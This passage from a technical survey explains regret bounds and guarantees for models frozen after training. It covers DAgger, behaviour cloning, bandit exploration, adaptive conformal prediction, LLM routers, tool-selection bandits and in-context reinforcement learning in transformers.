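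The algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) starts like behaviour cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would take there. The learner adds the labelled states to its dataset, trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeats the process. In early iterations the expert may also take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in irrelevant states. After $N$ iterations, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

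The guarantee comes from treating each iteration as one round of online learning. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss that measures policy $\pi$'s disagreement with the expert on the states that policy $\pi_i$ reached. If the learner's average regret over the $N$ rounds is at most $\gamma_N$, then

$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i)\le\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_i\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N.$$

On the left is the disagreement of the best policy on the states that it reaches itself, which are the states it will meet in use. No step requires the rounds to have the same distribution. The learner's changing policies produce a changing series of states, and a regret bound covers any series. The worst-case guarantee is therefore useful even when nobody is trying to make the learner fail. (The inequality assumes that the learner measures each loss exactly. With a limited number of episodes per iteration,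 there is again a term for sampling luck.)

Training on all the data so far is follow-the-leader, which failed badly when two experts alternated. Ross and colleagues avoid that failure by assuming strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. The squared distance in the guessing game is one such loss, and follow-the-leader worked there. Any other no-regret learner would also work.

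The first term on the right, written $\epsilon_N$, is the lowest average disagreement that any single policy in the class could have achieved on all the states collected. After a number of iterations roughly proportional to $uH$, the cost of the kept policy exceeds the expert's by at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 5 and $\epsilon_N$ is 0.1%, the bound is 0.5 plus the constant for 100 steps and 1 plus the constant for 200 steps. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ is as large as $H$ and DAgger's bound grows quadratically too. The bound is also weak if $\epsilon_N$ is large, which happens when no policy in the class can match the expert closely on both the expert's states and the learner's.

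Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The controller was a linear function of a small image's pixels, and a human expert supplied the steering. With plain imitation, training on more laps of expert driving did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly identical and none included a recovery from a mistake. With SMILe, an earlier method that builds up a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 iterations. After 15 iterations of DAgger, it did not fall at all.

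In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations contained no example of what to do next to an obstacle. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert labelled those positions and later policies learned to escape. The difference was much smaller on a handwriting task, where the model's earlier outputs affect only a small part of its input. Plain imitation recognised 83.6% of characters and DAgger 85.5%.

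### How much the interaction is worth

For more than a decade, theorists took the gap between $H^2$ and $H$ as the main argument for having an expert available during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of the gap came from how earlier work analysed behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth in $H$ if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the loss normally used to train language models.

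The logarithmic loss penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Added up over an episode, it measures how probable the policy makes the whole episode, which lets Foster and colleagues count errors by episode instead of by step. They consider the chance that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. The policy can lose reward only if there is a disagreement, and then it loses at most $R$, the largest total reward an episode can bring. The chance of a disagreement is the same whether the policy or the expert is acting, because the two take the same actions, and so reach the same states, until they first disagree. A policy that is unlikely to disagree with the expert in the expert's episodes is therefore also unlikely to do so in its own.

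For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and $n$ demonstrated episodes, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Take a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence. If an episode has 100 steps worth up to 1 each, the shortfall is at most 1.4 out of 100. With 1,000 steps it is at most 14 out of 1,000, the same proportion. The older analysis of behaviour cloning has an extra factor of $H$, so its limit would grow a hundredfold.

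This is consistent with the $H^2\epsilon$ bound, which still holds for a policy with a given error rate per step. In the older analysis, that rate is about $1/n$ regardless of episode length, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in an episode can be as high as $H/n$. In the newer analysis, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the episode is about $1/n$, and the rate per step falls as episodes get longer.

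Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve on this in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two policies in which every method, with or without an expert to consult, has a shortfall proportional to $H/n$, even though the expert can recover from any mistake while losing at most 1 unit of reward. DAgger keeps its advantage when a policy has separate parameters for each time step, because the policy must then learn each step from scratch, but they note that practical systems almost always share parameters across steps.

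Two of their assumptions matter a great deal for real systems. The first is that the policy class contains the expert. A linear function of a few hundred pixels can hardly reproduce a human driver, so the racing results do not contradict the theorem. When no available policy can copy the expert exactly, the learner will leave the expert's path, and labels for the states it then reaches are clearly useful. The second assumption is that the expert is deterministic. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert's actions vary, as a human writer's choice of words does, quadratic dependence on $H$ returns in the worst case, and consulting the expert online does not always remove it.

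In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with episode length once they had scaled the rewards so that total reward did not depend on length. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

### Testing options before fixing a choice

Bandit feedback gives a learner much less information than an expert who labels every state does, and low regret during training can then make the final model worse.

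A low-regret learner rarely tries options that look bad, so it ends training with little evidence about them. This does little harm while it is still learning, because it can return to a neglected option later, but a frozen model cannot. The relevant measure for a frozen model is simple regret, the expected gap between the best option and the one finally chosen. In *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) prove that a smaller guaranteed upper bound on total regret during training implies a larger lower bound on simple regret.

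Suppose 60% of users like answer style A and 50% like style B. A developer who knows neither figure can test both styles on 1,000 users before fixing one for the next million. The developer will choose the style with the higher approval rate in the test.

| Test on 1,000 users | Expected regret during the test | Chance of choosing B | Expected regret over the next million users |
|---|---|---|---|
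| 500 see A and 500 see B | 50 | about 0.07% | about 70 |
| 980 see A and 20 see B | 2 | about 19% | about 19,000 |

The uneven test leaves 48 fewer people disappointed while it runs but about 19,000 more afterwards. Twenty trials of B are too few to measure its approval reliably, since a lucky run can easily push the observed rate above 60%. Choosing the style that more users saw would avoid the mistake here but fail in other cases. If 70% of users liked B, its first 20 trials would still make it look worse than A about 17% of the time. A low-regret learner might then stop showing B, so A would be the style that more users saw.

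Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the limit as $r_n\ge e^{-C\bar R_n}$, where $r_n$ is the simple regret after $n$ trials, $\bar R_n$ is the regret accumulated during them, and $C$ is a positive constant. Good bandit algorithms keep $\bar R_n$ to a multiple of $\ln n$, so $r_n$ can shrink no faster than some power of $1/n$. If the developer tests all the options equally, $r_n$ shrinks exponentially. The survey also describes Successive Rejects, which drops the worst-looking option at the end of each phase and spends the remaining trials on the others.

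A model that will be frozen should usually explore more during training than one that will keep learning. Designs that explore once and then commit are based on this idea.

### Drawing one policy at random

Low regret is still enough for a decent fixed policy, although not for the best one. In reinforcement learning, the learner runs a policy $\pi_k$ in each of $K$ episodes, and its regret is the total amount by which these policies' expected rewards fall short of the best policy's. If the developer draws one of the $K$ policies at random and keeps it, its expected shortfall is the regret divided by $K$. No shortfall can be negative, so at most a third of them can exceed three times the average. The drawn policy's shortfall is therefore at most three times the average with probability at least two-thirds. Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, use this conversion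 to turn a regret bound for Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, into a guarantee for one fixed policy.

If the total regret over 10,000 episodes is 500, the average regret is 0.05 per episode, and the drawn policy is within 0.15 of the best with probability at least two-thirds. A developer who wants more certainty can make five independent draws. The chance that all five fall more than 0.15 short of the best is at most $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.4%, and the developer can test the five further to choose which one to keep.

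Policies, like neural networks, cannot be averaged. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average drives straight into it.

The same random draw can be used in the test of answer styles. After the uneven test, 20 of the 1,000 rounds used B, so the draw selects B with a probability of 2%, and the expected regret over the next million users is 2,000. That is much better than relying on 20 trials of B, but nearly 30 times worse than testing both styles equally. Part of the loss arises because the learner may have chosen the drawn policy only to find out about an action, and the frozen model will repeat that action in every episode without learning from the result.

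### What has to stay the same in use

Each conversion replaces the requirement to keep learning with a requirement that something about the world stays as it was in training.

| How the developer obtains the fixed model | What must still hold after release |
|---|---|
| Averages the learner's models, draws one, or picks one on held-out data | Inputs come from the training distribution |
| Trains on data whose dependence fades with time | The long-run distribution is unchanged |
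| Uses DAgger or behaviour cloning | The environment responds to actions as before, episodes start in similar states and are no longer than in training, and the expert's choices are still the right ones |
| Tests several options and keeps one | Each option succeeds as often as it did in the test |
| Draws one policy from a reinforcement learner | The environment, the rewards and the starting states are unchanged |

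DAgger doesn't need the inputs after deployment to match the expert's, so it requires less than the first row of the table might suggest. Its training already covers the inputs that the model's own behaviour produces. But if the racing track gets a new bend, the kart may reach states that no earlier policy reached, with no expert there to label them.

These conditions concern the model's surroundings, so the developer cannot confirm them by examining the weights. Releasing the model can break them, for instance if users discover which questions a chatbot answers well and send it more of the difficult ones they used to take elsewhere. The developer can also break them by connecting the model to a new tool or letting it work for longer. If a policy trained on episodes of 100 steps runs for 1,000, the linear bound does not cover the states it reaches after step 100, because training never sampled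 them. Multiplying the bound by ten therefore does not give a valid bound for the longer run.

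## Small online learners placed around a frozen model

If conditions may change after training, a developer can leave the model frozen and attach a small component that keeps learning after release. Even a component that adjusts only one number can have a guarantee that holds on every sequence of data, provided it receives the outcomes it needs.

### Adjusting the size of a prediction set

Suppose a frozen model forecasts each day's temperature, and its users want a range that contains the true temperature on 90% of days. Conformal prediction can produce such ranges for any model. The developer sets aside some past days not used in training, called calibration days, records the model's error on each, and finds the distance that 90% of these errors stay within. The range is the forecast plus or minus that distance. If the new day and the calibration days are exchangeable, meaning that every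 ordering of them is equally likely, the range contains the true temperature with about 90% probability. (I.i.d. data are always exchangeable.) If the climate changes, or the model is used in another city, the guarantee no longer holds.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range according to its own record. Their method keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$ and uses the distance that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of the calibration errors stay within. After each outcome it updates the level:

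$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The range contains every possible value if the level falls below 0 and is empty if the level rises above 1.

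The proof depends on those two extremes. A range that contains everything cannot miss, so a level below 0 always rises. An empty range always misses, so a level above 1 always falls. Every step is smaller than $\gamma$, so the level stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\Big(T\alpha-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t\Big),$$

and rearranging this gives

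$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\Big|=\frac{|\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}|}{\gamma T}\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the level starts at 0.1, the numerator is 0.91, and over 10,000 rounds the denominator is 100. The actual error rate is therefore within 0.0091 of the target, so there are between 909 and 1,091 misses. The derivation does not refer to the model or to where the data come from. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) analyses the version in which the training and calibration sets never change, where a malicious adversary may still pick the outcomes.

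Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and coverage (the proportion of outcomes inside the range) stayed close to the 90% target for all of them. With a fixed level, coverage fell well short for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election county by county, from the eastern time zone to Hawaii. Coverage dropped whenever the count moved into a new time zone with the fixed level, but not with the adaptive one. In both tests, however, they kept refitting the forecasting model to recent data, so the experiments measure the benefit of adapting the level but not how well the method works with a frozen model.

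### What an average error rate allows

A frozen model can fail completely while the method still meets the bound. Suppose the calibration errors never exceeded 5 degrees, but in a new city the model's forecast is always 15 degrees too low. Every finite range then misses. Starting from a level of 0.1, the method misses on the first 12 days, which takes the level below 0. It then repeats a ten-day cycle in which the range contains every temperature on nine days and misses on one. Over 10,000 days it misses 1,010 times, well within the limit, but none of its ranges is useful. A forecaster with no model could meet the target exactly by giving a range of all temperatures on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth.

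The bound gets tighter as the step size grows, even though larger steps make the level more erratic. A step size of 1 would cut the permitted gap over 10,000 rounds from 0.0091 to 0.0002, but a single miss would then lower the level by 0.9. Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 for their experiments to keep the level fairly stable, which raises the permitted gap over 10,000 rounds to about 0.018.

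A regret bound does not rule out such behaviour, even though the update is a form of gradient descent, which is a no-regret method. The update reduces the pinball loss, which for a 90% target is 0.9 for each degree by which the range falls short of the true temperature and 0.1 for each degree by which it extends past it. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that low regret on this loss does not imply the coverage guarantee. Suppose the distance needed alternates between 2 and 8 degrees and a learner uses 1.9 and 7.9. Its loss is 0.09 a day, while the best fixed distance, 8 degrees, has an average loss of 0.30. The learner's regret is therefore negative, even though its ranges never contain the true temperature.

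Ramalingam and colleagues show that a stronger condition, low swap regret, does work. Swap regret measures regret separately for each choice, over the rounds on which the learner made it. In the example, 2 degrees would have been better on all the days when the learner used 1.9, so its swap regret grows every day. Under mild smoothness assumptions, low swap regret is equivalent to having the right coverage on the rounds that used each threshold. A method that alternates between full and empty ranges fails this test, because its coverage is 100% on the rounds with full ranges and 0% on the rest.

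An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among users. If 1,000 of 10,000 predictions may miss, all 1,000 misses could concern the same small group. Ramalingam and colleagues extend the adaptive method by giving each group its own parameter, and prove that the number of misses in each group differs from its target by at most a multiple of $\sqrt T$.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes other variants, whose steps shrink over time. They keep the long-run guarantee, and if the data are i.i.d., the chance of a miss in each round also approaches the target, which the fixed-step method does not ensure.

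Neither change limits the size of the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's average range with the shortest fixed range that would have met the target in hindsight. On exchangeable data, a learner can match that range's length with a vanishing loss of coverage. On arbitrary sequences, a learner that stays within a factor $\mu$ of the best length must exceed the target miss rate by a factor of roughly $\ln(1/w)/\ln\mu$, where $w$ is the smallest length that matters as a fraction of the whole scale. If $w$ is 0.001 and the ranges may be five times too long, that factor is about 4.3, apart from a constant, so a 10% target miss rate could become something like 43%. Ordinary regret bounds have no such gap between the two settings, since the worst-case rate for experts is about the same as the rate for i.i.d. data. Srinivas also proves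 that no single algorithm is optimal for both exchangeable data and arbitrary sequences.

### When the true answer seldom arrives

The adaptive method can update only once the right answer is known, which happens with tomorrow's temperature but usually not with a user's question. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, study the case where the true label is revealed only when the prediction set contains it, as when a user picks the right item from a list of suggestions and otherwise leaves. They treat each threshold as an option in a bandit problem and bound the excess error rate by the average regret plus a remainder. But part of the remainder, as they define it, is the excess error rate itself, so low regret does not on its own force the excess to zero. For that, they rely on experiments in which the quantity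 behind that term shrank over time.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gets a cleaner result with less information. In each round, its method either outputs a set or requests the true label, for example by passing the case to a human. It never finds out whether the sets it outputs were right. It requests labels at random, much as Christiano proposed evaluating a random fraction of decisions, and uses each label to work out how well every threshold would have done.

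The choice of reward links regret to coverage. The reward is 0 if the prediction set misses the true label and between $\beta$ and 1 if the set contains it, with more for a tighter threshold. The set of all labels always gets exactly $\beta$, so the best fixed threshold gets a total reward of at least $\beta T$ over $T$ rounds. Since the reward never exceeds 1, the method's total reward is at most the number of rounds in which its set contains the label. If its regret is at most $N$, it must therefore have covered the label in at least $\beta T-N$ rounds.

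The expected regret is at most $T^{2/3}(2\sqrt{\ln M}+1)$ for $M$ thresholds. With 32 thresholds, 10,000 rounds and $\beta=0.9$, the method uses about 460 labels, but the guaranteed coverage is only 68%. Over a million rounds, it uses about 10,000 labels and the guarantee rises to 85%. Rounds used to collect labels count as misses. The bound holds for any data stream fixed in advance, but not against an opponent who reacts to the method's choices.

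Skalse and colleagues tried this on a safety monitor for chatbot prompts, a frozen classifier with one safe class and 13 risk classes. They had trained it only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on adversarial rewrites, which reword potentially harmful requests. Coverage stayed above the theoretical limit on both kinds of prompt, and the method received labels in about 5% of rounds. The adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, which received every label, produced modestly smaller sets at the same coverage.

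### Choosing among frozen models

Another kind of small learner is a router, which sends each request to one of several models. The usual reason for treating this as a bandit problem, given in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026), is that a system normally runs only one model per request. If the router also uses the content of the request, theorists call the problem a contextual bandit.

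*OrcaRouter* (2026) trains its router on records that include every model's result. Once deployed, the router can either stay fixed or keep updating from the results of the models it picks. A fixed router is another frozen model, and no regret bound applies to it after release.

A router that keeps learning may still need to give less weight to old observations. *ParetoBandit* (2026) does this steadily as observations age, because providers can change their prices or change the model behind an interface without announcing it. This would also have helped in the earlier example, where an updating copy of Hedge stuck to option A because of A's record in training.

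The amount of feedback limits how well a router can do. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that can observe results only $m$ times during $T$ requests. With $K$ models and $d$ features describing each prompt, its regret is of order $dT/\sqrt m$ if each observation covers every model, and $dT\sqrt{K/m}$ if it covers one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret per request therefore depends on $m$ but not on $T$, and halving it takes four times as much feedback. With 16 models, a router that sees one model's result at a time needs 16 times as many observations for the same bound, although each full observation requires running all 16 models.

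### OLIVIA: learning which tool to use

A bandit can also choose an agent's next action. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, work with agents that follow the ReAct pattern, in which a language model writes a short piece of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Just before the model names a tool, its last layer contains a vector $u$ that encodes the task and the steps so far. Normally the model multiplies this vector by fixed weights to score each possible next word. OLIVIA replaces those weights with a vector $\theta_a$ for each tool $a$, which keeps changing during use, and picks the tool with the highest value of

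$$\theta_a^\top u+c\sqrt{u^\top A_a^{-1}u}.$$

The first term estimates the tool's reward. The second is a bonus for tools rarely tried in similar situations, scaled by the constant $c$. After the chosen tool yields a reward $r$, OLIVIA adds $uu^\top$ to the matrix $A_a$ and $ru$ to a running total $b_a$, then sets $\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a$. Each $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix and each $b_a$ as the model's own representation of the tool's name, so the first choices draw on what the frozen model already encodes. This is LinUCB, a standard algorithm for contextual bandits.

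Yu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on four tool-use benchmarks, with the tasks in random order. They compared OLIVIA with an unchanging ReAct agent and with CLIN, which adapts by keeping written notes on earlier tasks in the model's context. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that the agent chose.

| Model and benchmark | Fixed ReAct agent | CLIN | OLIVIA |
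|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-4B, TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.211 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-4B, TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 0.272 | 0.307 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B, ToolBench | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.420 |
| Mistral-7B, TaskBench | 0.178 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Mistral-7B, TaskBench-MM | 0.146 | 0.127 | 0.207 |
| Mistral-7B, BFCL | 0.281 | 0.324 | 0.352 |

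OLIVIA beat the fixed agent in all eight cases and CLIN in seven. A separate bandit baseline did worse than the fixed agent in all eight, so online learning was not enough by itself. Learning could also be slow. One task required a short web link for a company event. In episode 3, OLIVIA chose only irrelevant tools. When the task recurred in episode 935, it found all three correct tools, but only after three calls to film and television services.

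The rewards came from the benchmarks' answer keys. OLIVIA received a reward of 1 whenever it chose a tool on the list of correct tools still to be used, and the length of that list set how many steps it could take. A deployed agent has no such list, so it would need another source of reward after each call. Yu and colleagues give no regret theorem. They measured regret only on artificial data with known reward weights, where it was 8.2 after 100 rounds with a reward at every step and 56.3 with a reward only at the end. The usual theory for LinUCB assumes that expected reward is a linear function of $u$, which nobody has established for a language model's internal vectors. It also compares each choice only with the best one available in the same situation, so it doesn't count the reward lost when earlier choices lead to a worse situation.

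### The frozen model sets the limit

For any of these components, the comparison class is the set of settings the component can choose from. If $S$ is that set and $f$ is the frozen model or collection of models, a regret bound gives

$$\text{total loss}\le\min_{s\in S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(s,f)+\text{Regret}_T.$$

Learning reduces only the second term. Suppose 40% of requests concern mathematics, 40% law and 20% medicine. One model answers only the mathematics requests correctly, and another only the law requests. A learner that competes with the best single model is guaranteed about 40% correct answers. A router that also uses the subject of each request can approach 80%, but more feedback cannot raise it above that because neither model answers the medical requests correctly.

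The same limit affects the size of prediction sets. Skalse and colleagues note that if a classifier always gives the true label the lowest probability, even the best threshold has to include nearly every label to reach high coverage. They conclude that bounding the size of the sets requires an assumption about the classifier or the data. In OLIVIA, if two tasks produce the same vector $u$ but need different tools, no choice of weights will select the right tool for both.

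A developer can improve the first term by giving the component more settings. When Skalse and colleagues went from 8 thresholds to 64 on the rewritten prompts, the average set shrank from 5.75 labels to 2.99, while coverage fell from 78% to 72%. The choice of what to adjust can matter more than the number of settings. For the model that forecasts 15 degrees too low, recalibrating on recent errors would give a range 30 degrees wide, with 15 degrees on either side of the forecast. A component that could also add a constant to the forecast would learn to add 15, and the range could then be as narrow as it was in the old city.

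## How a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

A regret bound concerns the choices a learner makes, and it doesn't matter where the learner stores what it has learned. The bound applies to a rule that takes the history of earlier rounds and returns probabilities for the next choice, and that rule can stay the same for ever. Hedge is such a rule. In any round, its weight on expert $k$ depends only on the experts' total losses so far:

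$$w_{t,k}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1,k}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1,j}}}.$$

A program could run Hedge without storing anything between rounds by recomputing each expert's total loss from a transcript each time, and it would still have the same regret bound. A neural network with frozen weights could do the same if its input contained the transcript.

This does not contradict the earlier result that every frozen set of weights on two options fails on some sequence. That result assumes the choice probabilities are frozen, but here only the function that computes them is. Suppose a network that computed Hedge's formula started with an empty context on the day of release, and option B was right for the next 1,000 rounds. The network would lose only about 10, like the restarted copy of Hedge. Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. However, nobody programs the formula into the network.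 Training has to produce it, so the guarantee is only as strong as the argument that training succeeded.

### Training a model to predict the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a transformer to learn in this way in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most large language models, and their attention layers let the computation at each position use information from earlier positions. The paper's model, called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), trains on many small decision problems, or tasks, for which the developer knows the best action.

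To make a training example, the developer draws a task at random and records a series of interactions with it, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting reward. The developer then draws another state and labels it with the task's best action in that state. The network receives the record and the new state, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to the label. Training uses records of every length, from a single interaction to several hundred.

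When the network is used on an unknown task, its weights stay fixed and its context starts empty. In each round, the network produces a probability for every action. The system then draws an action from these probabilities and adds the action and its reward to the context.

The network explores without being trained to. Suppose that in half of the training tasks option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B 30%, and that in the other half the rates are reversed. Each training record is labeled with the better option. Among the records that contain only one trial, a success with A, 70% have the label A. The best prediction is therefore 0.7 for A, and a network that has learned this prediction and samples its choice from it will still choose B 30% of the time. It explores less as evidence accumulates, and after three successes and one failure of A, it will choose A about 84% of the time.

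This behaviour is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in bandit problems. A posterior sampler starts with probabilities for the possible tasks, updates them using the record, draws one task according to the updated probabilities, and acts as if that task were the true one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a trained DPT as doing this implicitly. The network need not represent tasks internally, as long as its output probabilities match the sampler's.

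 The network need not represent tasks anywhere inside it, as long as its output probabilities match the sampler's.

Lee and colleagues prove that the match is exact under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that the network has learned the correct probability of each label for every possible record. Another is that the actions in the training records depended only on what had already happened in the task. If an expert who knew the answer had chosen them, the frequency of an action would be evidence that the action was good. A network trained on such records could then wrongly treat its own past choices as evidence, because in use the actions in the record are its own. For tasks with several steps, the theorem also requires a modified form of training, in which the network is also shown the best actions for other states. In bandit problems, the modified training is the same as the original.

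With these assumptions, DPT inherits the regret bound of posterior sampling. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, its expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret per episode therefore goes to zero as $K$ grows. The factor $C$ limits how much more common any task can be in use than it was in training. It appears because expected regret in each task is never negative, so making a task $C$ times as common can multiply its contribution by at most $C$. If B is the better option in half of the training tasks but in 90% of the tasks met in use, $C$ is 1.8. If a task that never occurred in training turns up in use, no finite $C$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

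This guarantee is weaker than Hedge's because it holds only on average over tasks and requires the rewards within each task to follow fixed distributions. If the better option in the example changes from A to B after 500 rounds, an exact posterior sampler will typically need about 500 more rounds to switch to B, because, like ordinary Hedge, it gives old and new evidence equal weight.

The learned rule can still be better than the algorithm that produced its training records. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on linear bandits, where an option's expected reward is a linear function of $d$ features, using records from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the features. With $A$ options, the bound is of order $d\sqrt K$ for DPT and $\sqrt{AK}$ for the algorithm that made the records, a tenfold difference when there are 10 features and 10,000 options. In their experiments, DPT clearly outperformed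 that algorithm and came close to LinUCB, which was given the features.

### Whether trained networks are posterior samplers

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested trained networks for two properties that any posterior sampler must have. One is that records containing the same evidence lead to the same probabilities. In the example with two options, a success with A followed by a failure with A should have the same effect as those results in the reverse order.

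The other property is that the probabilities the network would give after further rounds average out to its current one. After one success of A, the sampler's probability for A is 0.70. By its estimate, another trial of A would succeed with probability 0.58, raising the figure to about 0.845, or fail with probability 0.42, lowering it to 0.50. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is again 0.70. If it were higher, there would already be reason to give A a higher probability.

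DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards and can generate their own continuations of a record. In all three types of bandit they tried, DPT and both variants lacked the first property, and the variants also lacked the second. The networks lacked these properties even when their decisions were about as good as Thompson sampling's. Forcing the networks to ignore the order of the record did not solve the problem.

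A trained DPT may therefore have low regret without being a posterior sampler. But the proof of the regret bound relies on posterior sampling, so it doesn't cover such a network, and the evidence for the network's low regret comes only from experiments on the tasks tested.

### How training errors enter the regret

In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) drop the assumption of a perfect fit. They ask whether a transformer can compute a good learning algorithm and how close training brings it to one.

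For the first question, they construct transformers that approximate three known algorithms. For LinUCB, successive layers carry out steps of gradient descent to fit a linear reward model to the record. Thompson sampling for linear bandits also requires the square root of a matrix, which the layers approximate. In both cases the number of layers grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so by this construction a network for 10,000 rounds needs about ten times as many layers as one for 100. The third algorithm, UCB-VI, is for tasks with several steps and adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. Its transformer needs $2H+8$ layers for episodes of $H$ steps, but the layers get wider as the number of episodes grows.

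The existence of suitable weights does not mean that training will find them. Lin and colleagues consider a network trained on $n$ recorded runs of $T$ rounds each, with a target action for every round. The target may be the choice of a learning algorithm such as LinUCB, or the best action, as in DPT. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the network's expected total reward differs from that of the algorithm it should have learned by at most

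$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures how many different algorithms the network could represent, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of these is from the intended one. Adding this expression to the intended algorithm's regret gives a bound on the network's regret.

The factor $T^2$ arises in the same way as the $H^2$ in behaviour cloning, since an early error changes the record on which all later choices are based. The regret of LinUCB grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the training error dominates over a long run. For a released network $n$ is fixed, and the bound is uninformative once it exceeds $T$. It can therefore provide a guarantee for a planned number of rounds, but not for indefinite use.

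The proof requires a great deal of data even for a short run. To keep the error term to order $\sqrt T$, the number of training runs, $n$, must be of order $T^3\ln\mathcal N$. In the LinUCB construction, $\ln\mathcal N$ can be of order $T^{3.5}$ when the numbers of features and options are fixed. For 100 rounds, this is about $10^{13}$ training runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. But in preliminary simulations, Lin and colleagues obtained transformers that learn in context, so training probably needs far less data than the proof requires.

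The remaining factor, $\mathcal R$, measures the mismatch between the algorithm that collected the records and the one the network should learn. If they are the same, $\mathcal R$ is 1, but the network learns to imitate the collecting algorithm, and if that algorithm is poor, more data will not make the network good. If the records are instead labeled with the best actions, they can come from a poor algorithm, but the mismatch may be very large. Suppose the collecting algorithm chose between two options at random in each of 20 rounds, while the algorithm to be learned is certain of its choice every time. Then $\mathcal R$ is $2^{20}$, about a million, and the error bound is about 1,000 times larger than if the two algorithms were the same.

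Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try another way to avoid depending on good recorded actions. In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, they train a transformer to estimate the long-run value of each action from the rewards in its context, rather than to copy the recorded actions.

### Making decisions with a next-token predictor

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in text that is not labelled with the best actions to take. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) investigates when such a predictor can guide decisions with low regret against an adversary.

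In their setting, each token is a state of the world, such as the next movement of a price. The predictor gives a probability for each possible state, the decision maker chooses an action, and then the state becomes known. The decision maker knows the reward for every action in every state, so it gets full feedback.

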